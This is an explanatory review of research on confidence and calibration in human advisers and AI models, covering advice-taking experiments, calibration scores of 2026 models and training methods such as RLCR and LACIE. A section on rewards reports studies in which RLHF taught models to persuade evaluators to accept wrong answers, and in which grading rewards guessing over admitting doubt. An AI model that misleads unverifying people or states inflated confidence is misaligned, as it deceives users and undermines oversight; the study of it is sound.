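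These students did see how the stocks performed. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, explain that both advisers always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of 24 stocks, but the overconfident one was always 15 percentage points more confident. Seeing the outcomes might not expose this overconfidence. If one adviser always said "75%" and the other always said "90%", the "90%" would be closer to the truth on all 18 correct predictions, so a student who compared them stock by stock would favour the overconfident adviser 18 times out of 24. But that adviser would have the worse Brier score, 0.21 against 0.1875, because each of the six errors would add much more to it.

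*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In the second, as The Psychologist describes it, participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the uncertain witness more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

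The error that changed participants' minds was unrelated to the accident. In Goldman's terms, they used an exoteric matter, which they could check, to judge testimony on an esoteric one, which they could not. A parent could try the same with a chatbot by asking about something they know well. But a system can be reliable about football and unreliable about drug doses, so its confidence on one subject may be a poor guide to its confidence on the other.

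Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) reported two more experiments with accident witnesses in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*. They concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how the two are related. If so, people who never learn outcomes would never revise that assumption.

Sah and colleagues tested this by controlling who learned the outcomes. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. They knew the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Advisers gave a ten-pound range, with a stated confidence that averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. The accurate advisers were right on all five photographs for which they stated a confidence, and the inaccurate ones were wrong on all five.

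In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They gave the lowest credibility rating, 2.23, to the confident adviser who was always wrong, compared with 2.84 for the unconfident adviser who was always wrong. Among accurate advisers, they rated the confident one more credible, at 4.00 compared with 3.67 for the unconfident one.

The second study had 377 participants. Some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some could buy it, and some got none. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

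| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if inaccurate |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No significant effect |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant effect |

When participants received free feedback, advisers' accuracy mattered, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was not significant. Without feedback, confidence mattered and accuracy made no significant difference. Participants without feedback rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate, even though they could look at the photographs themselves.

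This supports the view that people need outcomes to penalise overconfidence, but the penalty was narrower than the credibility ratings suggest. In both studies, participants with free feedback moved less towards advisers who were wrong, whether or not those advisers had been confident. The extra penalty for being confidently wrong appeared only in what participants said about the adviser. The overconfidence was also extreme. An adviser who is 95% sure five times and wrong all five times is much easier to catch than one who claims to be 95% sure but is right 80% of the time. Price and Stone's students continued to prefer a mildly overconfident adviser even when they could see the outcomes.

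Some people may discount high confidence even before they see it proven wrong. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. A reflective parent might therefore distrust a forecast of next month's weather given with 99% confidence but accept a drug dose given with the same confidence, because the dose sounds like settled fact.

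The participants who had to pay for feedback most resemble a parent who could check an answer with some effort. Each purchase cost one lottery ticket, and a photograph could earn at most two, so declining was not necessarily careless. About 44% bought feedback at least once. The figure was 53% for those with an unconfident adviser and 35% for those with a confident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often people bought feedback.

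Decision theory recommends checking the less confident adviser if confidence reflects accuracy. Here the researchers had set confidence independently of accuracy, so the same habit steered people away from the advisers who most needed checking. An overconfident AI could similarly make its errors more persuasive and make people less likely to look for them.

None of these experiments shows whether laypeople can use confidence to pick out an adviser's wrong answers. Each adviser in the weight studies was either always confident or always unconfident, and either always right or always wrong. Participants could learn whether to trust an adviser, but not whether the adviser's confidence in a particular answer predicted its accuracy.

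### Whether people dislike doubt itself

Advisers and AI developers would have a strong reason to hide doubt if people penalised every admission of it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested whether people do so in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events with the help of advice and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not penalise advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

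Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". "There is a 70% chance" and "I'm not sure, but probably" can describe the same belief, but the first suggests that the adviser knows the odds, while the second suggests a lack of knowledge. An AI's "60% confident" about a drug dose is harder to classify. It gives a number, but the uncertainty can only be the system's own, because the right dose is not a future event.

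A larger follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), measured whether people act on uncertain advice. It reports 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results. Participants made a prediction, saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most studies chose whether to submit their own prediction or that guess for a possible bonus. Some saw only the best guess, such as 45 points in total, while others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In all but one study, people who saw an interval followed the advice more, though the difference was not always significant.

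This finding should reassure developers who worry that expressing uncertainty will drive users away, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants uncertainty to help people identify which answers to doubt. In each sports study, the interval had the same width for every game. Like the flat report that put "80%" beside all 800 answers, it gave no indication of which forecasts were worse, yet people found the advice more convincing with it. The increase did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether participants had information about the adviser's past performance. A display of uncertainty can therefore raise trust without helping anyone find an error. Separate experiments have tested how people respond to a chatbot's confidence.

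### Track records from institutions

Individuals may not need to learn outcomes themselves if someone else records them. Few people track their weather forecaster's accuracy, but Sah and colleagues name meteorologists and sports handicappers as advisers whose past calibration is easy to assess. They contrast these advisers with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague or too long-term to assess easily. Researchers can also build such a record. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examines one for political forecasts.

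Goldman argues that novices who can verify a few experts' track records can reasonably extend some trust to the many others whom those experts train or recommend. He ends by asking what "communicational intermediaries" might help novices move beyond blind trust. An organisation that tests advisers and publishes the results would be one such intermediary.

Ordinary credentials do not show that an expert is well calibrated. A doctor can have the knowledge and skill that a medical degree certifies and still be too sure of a diagnosis. Experience does not automatically correct this. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that extensive practice with clear and immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that life rarely provides such feedback. Police officers, for example, become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience, although they get poor feedback.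 To assess an adviser's calibration, an institution therefore has to record how often the adviser is right at each level of confidence.

Stated confidence is easier to check against accuracy in AI than in people. No patient could ask a doctor thousands of test questions, but a testing organisation can ask a chatbot and publish the share of right answers at 95% confidence, 80% confidence and so on. Since many people use the same model, one record could help all of them. But the record has to match the use. Results from multiple-choice science questions may not apply to questions about children's medicines, and a new version of the model may need a new record.

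People also have to see the record of past accuracy. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, free feedback led people to respond to accuracy, but more than half of those who had to pay for feedback never bought any. A calibration table in a technical report is more like the paid feedback, because a parent would have to know it exists, find it and understand it. If a chatbot's "95%" answers to dosing questions have been right only 80% of the time, the interface could show "80%" so that the parent doesn't have to make the correction.

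Hardwig's point about chains of reliance still applies, because a parent who can't check the dose can't check the testing organisation's answer key either. The parent would be trusting the testers to be competent and independent of the developer. That may still be better than trusting the chatbot alone, since rival experts can examine the tests and expose mistakes in them. But where nobody knows the right answers, an institution can't compile a full track record and has to rely on partial substitutes, such as spot checks on the questions that experts can settle.

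## Measurements of whether AI confidence tracks error

A tester with an answer key can build the track record that the parent cannot. The tester marks an AI's answers to many questions and compares each mark with the confidence the AI gave for that answer.

### From an answer key to a score

In a small test from November 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave a probability for each conjecture and then attempted them. After the researchers removed unclear or already solved entries, 87 conjectures remained, and the model had solved nine of them.

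| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives a *calibration curve*. If the model were perfectly calibrated, the two columns would match. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of conjectures in each row. Here the ECE is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points. Yet the AUROC is 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

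The two scores can differ this much because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Subtracting 50 percentage points from every forecast would cut the ECE to about 0.04 and leave the AUROC at 0.714. Nobody could have known the size of that correction before seeing the results, but the order was useful without it. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70.

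These forecasts were made before the work began, and ratings of finished answers might track error better. The model also chose the conjectures itself, and nine successes are too few to estimate an AUROC precisely.

A model can also have good calibration but weak discrimination. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, but its score for how far confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones was only 8.5 points. The best model tested scored 12.4. An average gap near zero can also hide overconfidence on some pictures and underconfidence on others.

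### Scores of recent models

Much of the hope that a model's confidence tracks whether it is right goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which found that models could give well-calibrated confidence if researchers asked in the right way. Later studies confirmed that confidence carries some information about error, but found that it tends to be much higher than accuracy. Results from 2026 vary widely, even among leading models.

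Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence in all 123 answers between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It rated 97 answers at 90 or above, and about 95% of those were right.

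The difference matters most to someone deciding which answers to check. In a harder version, where the folder also held many irrelevant documents, the two models were almost equally accurate (79% and 78%). The table shows the errors a reader would have caught by checking every answer rated below 90. It leaves out a few Fable 5 answers that had no usable rating.

| Model | Answers to check | Errors among them | All errors | AUROC, from grouped ratings |
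|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 37 of 118 | 14 | 23 | about 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5 of 123 | 4 | 26 | about 0.57 |

The reader would have found most of Fable 5's errors by checking less than a third of its answers, but would have missed 22 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 errors. The exact numbers are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a rating of at least 80, or about 50% after a provisional correction for the grading errors.

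In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues found a similar spread with 200 unpublished four-option questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so giving 83% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.143. Its lower score means its confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones, though the unknowable questions made this easier.

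Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. So a buyer can't assume that a new model, or another model from the same company, is well calibrated.

### Expert-level questions

AI models can be very poorly calibrated on questions a layperson cannot check, which are the questions that matter most here. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 difficult questions written mostly by academics. Scale AI asks models for an answer and a confidence level, and reports a calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

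In Scale AI's figures of February 18, 2026, reproduced in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points. A model with the same accuracy that stated 96% confidence in every answer would have about the same calibration error. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49 points.

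These numbers are probably worse than they would be on ordinary expert questions, because the test's organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or done no better than chance on it. The research organisation FutureHouse also suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, some of the measured overconfidence comes from correct answers that were marked wrong.

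Other expert-level tests give milder results, but calibration depends heavily on the kind of question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on multiple-choice forecasts about scientific mechanisms. On questions about whether a future advance was feasible, every model's ECE was between 0.16 and 0.31. Both models were overconfident on these feasibility questions, and testing them only on the multiple-choice questions would have missed this.

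Where calibration errors fall on the confidence scale also matters. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13. Almost all models were worst calibrated at the two highest confidence levels, where a reader would accept an answer without checking. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of only 0.008 at the top level.

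Experts may be better than a model at spotting the questions it will get wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' confidence was poorly calibrated, but the models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. An expert's rating of a question, even without an answer, might therefore help a layperson decide when to doubt the AI.

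### What stated confidence predicts

A model's stated confidence may be poorly calibrated because it is an inaccurate estimate of the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested another explanation, that stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model will keep its answer.

In the first phase of each test, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be right. It either chose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, it saw the question and its answer again and had to either commit, which would give a fictitious user the answer, or abstain, which would give the user "I don't know". The prompts in the first phase did not mention the second.

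GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 answered without reasoning first. They answered short factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran had converted to a four-option format, and ten-option science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro. Four other runs used step-by-step reasoning, with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode. These runs also included hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

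Kumaran compared the ratings with calibrated token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, this means dividing each option's log probability by a constant *T*, converting the results back to probabilities that add up to 1, and taking the probability of the chosen option. *T* is the value that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions with known answers. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. If GPT-4o made one option 1,000 times as probable as each of the other three, calibration would lower that option's probability from 99.7% to about 64%.

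In the models that did not reason, calibrated token probabilities had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels and roughly 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated numbers. The range for the numbers excludes one case in which Gemma 4 gave over 98% of its answers a rating of 100. Calibrating the token probabilities used the correct answers, but rescaling the stated numbers in the same way would not have raised their AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had found the same advantage for token probabilities, but Kumaran co-wrote both papers, so the two results are not fully independent.

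Stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer or abstain much better than it predicted correctness. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for that choice and 0.61 for correctness. Kumaran calls the difference the *decision–truth gap*, which averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

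Stated confidence could predict a model's abstentions better than its errors even if it were purely an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, but a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are still wrong.

To rule this out, Kumaran used linear regression to remove from the labelled ratings everything that token probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities what the ratings could account for, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). In these models, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't account for therefore seems to reflect commitment,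 provided that token probabilities capture most of the evidence for the answer.

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activations just after it answered and before any prompt about abstaining. A simple classifier trained on these activations reached an AUROC of 0.94 when predicting whether the model would later abstain, but one trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

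Kumaran then used *steering* to test for cause and effect. Kumaran took the average difference between the activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, removed the part that overlapped with token probability, and added the rest to the model's activations as it chose between committing to an answer and abstaining. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. But steering with a direction based on token probability also changed the abstention rate, so stated confidence is not the only thing linked to the decision. Kumaran ran this test on only one model.

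The advantage of token probabilities did not carry over to reasoning models. The table lists the AUROC for correctness, first for labelled ratings and then for calibrated token probabilities.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA, hard questions | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, no reasoning | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.71 | – | – |
| Qwen 3, reasoning | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.56 | – |
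| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.55 |

Stated confidence did better than the probability of the final token in four of the seven comparisons that used reasoning models, including all three on the hardest question sets. This is probably because a reasoning model has often settled on an option before it writes the answer, so the token's probability is high whether the answer is right or wrong. Stated confidence still predicted a model's commitment to its answer better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models.

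So the parent can learn more from "95%" about whether the chatbot will stick to the dose than about whether the dose is right. Asking "Are you sure?" would probably add little, because the reply is likely to depend on much the same internal state as the number. A low number is still some reason for doubt, since stated confidence predicted errors better than chance in most tests. But at an AUROC of 0.62, assuming no ties, the wrong answer would have the higher confidence in 38% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

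How far this applies to current chatbots is uncertain. Kumaran tested no Claude models and nothing from the GPT-5 series. The grouped ratings from Fable 5 in Sánchez's audit separated right answers from wrong ones better than most of the ratings in Kumaran's study, though on different questions. The tests also differed from normal use, since most questions were multiple choice and the prompts told models to rate their answers without explanation. The standard prompt for phase two warned that some questions had no correct option and urged caution. A neutral version cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the decision–truth gap remained.

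### Repeated samples and rival answers

Someone who can't see token probabilities can still ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) compared this with asking a model to rate its answer, and found that agreement was the strongest existing method overall. Too many of the ratings were at the very top of the scale. When the small model Qwen3-8B answered trivia questions, even the strictest rating threshold that accepted any answers let through 24% of the wrong ones.

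Ratings can also contradict each other. A model with little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to *suggestibility*. When a model has little information on a topic, it relies more on the prompt, so it becomes more confident in a claim just because the claim appears there. They add that this isn't necessarily irrational, since someone stating a claim can be some evidence for it.

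The researchers tested the explanation by having Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and judge each answer separately. They asked the model whether the candidate was correct and measured its confidence by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". At most one of several incompatible answers can be right, so the confidence levels should add up to no more than 1 after adjusting for duplicates. The totals often exceeded 1 and were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, perhaps because the model had made a lucky guess.

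Their method, *distractor-normalized coherence* (DINCO), uses these totals to reduce inflated confidence. The model first generates plausible alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and rates each one separately. The adjusted confidence is

*c*₀ / max(1, *c*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ),

where *c*₀ is the confidence in the original answer, *c*ᵢ is the confidence in distractor *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. A separate language model sets the weights, which are low for distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer.

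Suppose a chatbot reports 90% confidence in a dose of 210 mg but, when asked separately about two other doses, reports 60% for 140 mg and 30% for 280 mg. If DINCO gives each answer full weight, the total is 1.8, and the adjusted confidence in 210 mg is 0.9/1.8 = 50%. DINCO then averages this with the agreement among repeated samples. If seven of ten samples give 210 mg, the agreement is 70% and the final confidence is 60%.

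Averaging helps because generating an answer and judging it are partly separate tests. In the trivia experiment, the model's most likely answer was also its highest-rated one on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. DINCO lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with the best existing method. With ten calls to the model, it also did better than agreement among 100 samples, so more computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

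A parent could try a crude version by asking the chatbot, in new conversations, how likely several other doses are to be right. If the chatbot strongly endorses two different doses as the single correct one, the parent can tell without knowing any medicine that at least one endorsement is wrong. But consistent answers would be much weaker evidence that the dose is right. A model that repeats a wrong dose in every sample may also rate every alternative near zero, and DINCO would then barely change the model's confidence in the wrong dose.

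## Training and auditing honest confidence without an answer key

A developer with an answer key can train a model to state its confidence accurately and can measure how accurate the stated confidence is. The usual tool is a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated confidence and the outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest penalty on average.

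The Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and *q*² for a wrong one. The expected penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The stated number affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. If a dose has a 60% chance of being right, stating "60%" gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating "90%" gives 0.33. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between *q* and the outcome. Stating "60%" would then give an average penalty of 0.48 and "100%" only 0.40, so exaggerating would lower the penalty.

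None of this works unless someone knows whether the answer was right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration needs an external source of ground truth because the model can't compute the target itself. A developer without an answer key could use an evaluator's verdict instead, but the model would then learn to predict the evaluator, and *p* would become the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. If the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, the best confidence for the model to report on the dose that is 60% likely to be right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 80%.

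### Rewards for guessing and for approval

Many developers have answer keys but use them in a way that discourages models from admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most leading tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

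Some errors start in initial training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that after this stage the model will give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Grading helps explain why later training does not teach the model to express uncertainty instead.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

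*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating a penalty for errors in advance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*, which is Chow's rule again. With *t* at 50%, an error loses one point, and the two models would score −51 and −4 per 100 questions.

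Rewarding a model for approval by people who cannot check its answers creates a different incentive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this incentive in small models of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to earn high scores from a second model, the *reward model*, which imitates human ratings. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and to argue for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer.

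After the models were trained, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model had learned from ratings of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from general chat preferences. In a programming version, which rewarded models for passing two easy tests, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved.

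Later work casts doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the original study's code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the text at all. When they reran the chat-preference version with full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

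A reward model that has never seen the text resembles a non-expert, since it can judge only whether an argument sounds right. Supplying the text gave it a way to check. The original experiment may therefore say more about oversight by people who cannot verify answers than about ordinary RLHF. This reading is tentative, however, because when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

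### Training with a scoring rule

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to the usual right-or-wrong training reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. If *q* equals the true probability *p* that the answer is right, the average reward is *p*². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately.

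The reward must include the point for correctness. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model gets a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Keeping the point but doubling the penalty makes the expected reward *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 50%. A certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence then scores higher than an honest attempt at a hard question. On a reading test with some source texts removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 9.6% with the doubled penalty and 21.0% with right-or-wrong training. But on one set of mathematics problems, accuracy hardly changed.

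RLCR is also linked to the decision theory of referral. Suppose a grader draws a threshold *t* at random after the model states its confidence. The grader counts the answer as an abstention if the stated confidence is below *t*, and otherwise applies the quiz scores above. If *t* has density 2(1 − *t*), which makes low thresholds more likely, the average score equals the RLCR reward. Training with this reward therefore prepares a model for readers with many different thresholds, from someone who can easily phone a pharmacist to someone who can't.

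Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either reading questions or mathematics. They then tested it on familiar kinds of questions and on five or six unfamiliar sets, including trivia and GPQA.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar / unfamiliar | ECE, familiar / unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
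| Reading, RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% / 50.9% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

RLCR improved calibration in every test with little loss of accuracy, but calibration was nearly perfect on reading questions and much worse on unfamiliar ones. After training on reading questions, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well on both kinds of test, as measured by AUROC. A reader could therefore still benefit from sending the lowest-rated answers to an expert, but could be badly misled by taking "90%" literally.

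LACIE (listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence) trains the whole wording of an answer, including tone and added detail, which can make a wrong answer persuasive even if it states no percentage. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. They removed the answer from each reply, and a second model, the listener, accepted or rejected the reply based on how confident it sounded. Training then favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and ranked accepted wrong answers lowest.

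Five people then judged replies from the original and trained versions of a small Mistral model, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers these people knew. False acceptances fell from 32 of 79 replies to 17 of 78, while correct acceptances went from 31 to 30. People made the right decision on 52% of the original model's replies and 69% of the trained model's. The deference baseline was 47% for both. The study was tiny, but it is direct evidence that training a model can help non-experts notice its errors. Part of the gain may come from replies of "I don't know", which take no skill to reject. In a separate automatic test, the trained model abstained on about a quarter of questions.

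LACIE depends on the answer key as much as RLCR does. Without it, the same procedure could reward only the listener's acceptance, which would train the model to persuade.

### Transfer to questions nobody can check

A developer can use these methods on questions with known answers and hope that the honesty carries over to questions without them. Results so far are mixed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on SimpleQA, even though it knew few of the answers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a method called CREDO stayed better calibrated than RLCR and other methods when the researchers moved models between mathematics and code.

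Other transfers failed. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that training confidence on correct labels beat other methods on trivia but not on biomedical questions. This is close to the parent's situation, where the developer has plenty of easy facts to train on but the user asks about medicine. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to transfer confidence information in a model's internal activations between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and found no stable benefit.

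Similarity between tasks seems to matter more for transfer than difficulty alone. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. Transfer from easier to harder problems is the useful direction for oversight, but both sets contain mathematics problems. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also found that transfer worked best between tasks that require similar thinking. Training on a variety of tasks helped too. A calibrator trained on seven question sets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, which was not among them, compared with 0.142 for the better of two calibrators trained on GAIA itself.

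Another limit is that training can reward only the confidence levels a model actually produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. If a model almost always reports "95%", training can rarely reward it for reporting "40%". Newer methods change what the model learns to report, but they still depend on known correct answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains agreement among repeated answers to track correctness.

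All of these studies had to measure transfer on questions with answer keys. They therefore test whether calibration survives a change of subject, but not whether it survives when no one will ever mark the answer. If a model can distinguish questions that resemble those in its training, the reward encourages accuracy on those questions but not particularly on others. The best available test is to train on questions that laypeople can check and measure calibration on questions that only experts can check.

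### Consistency, other models and later outcomes

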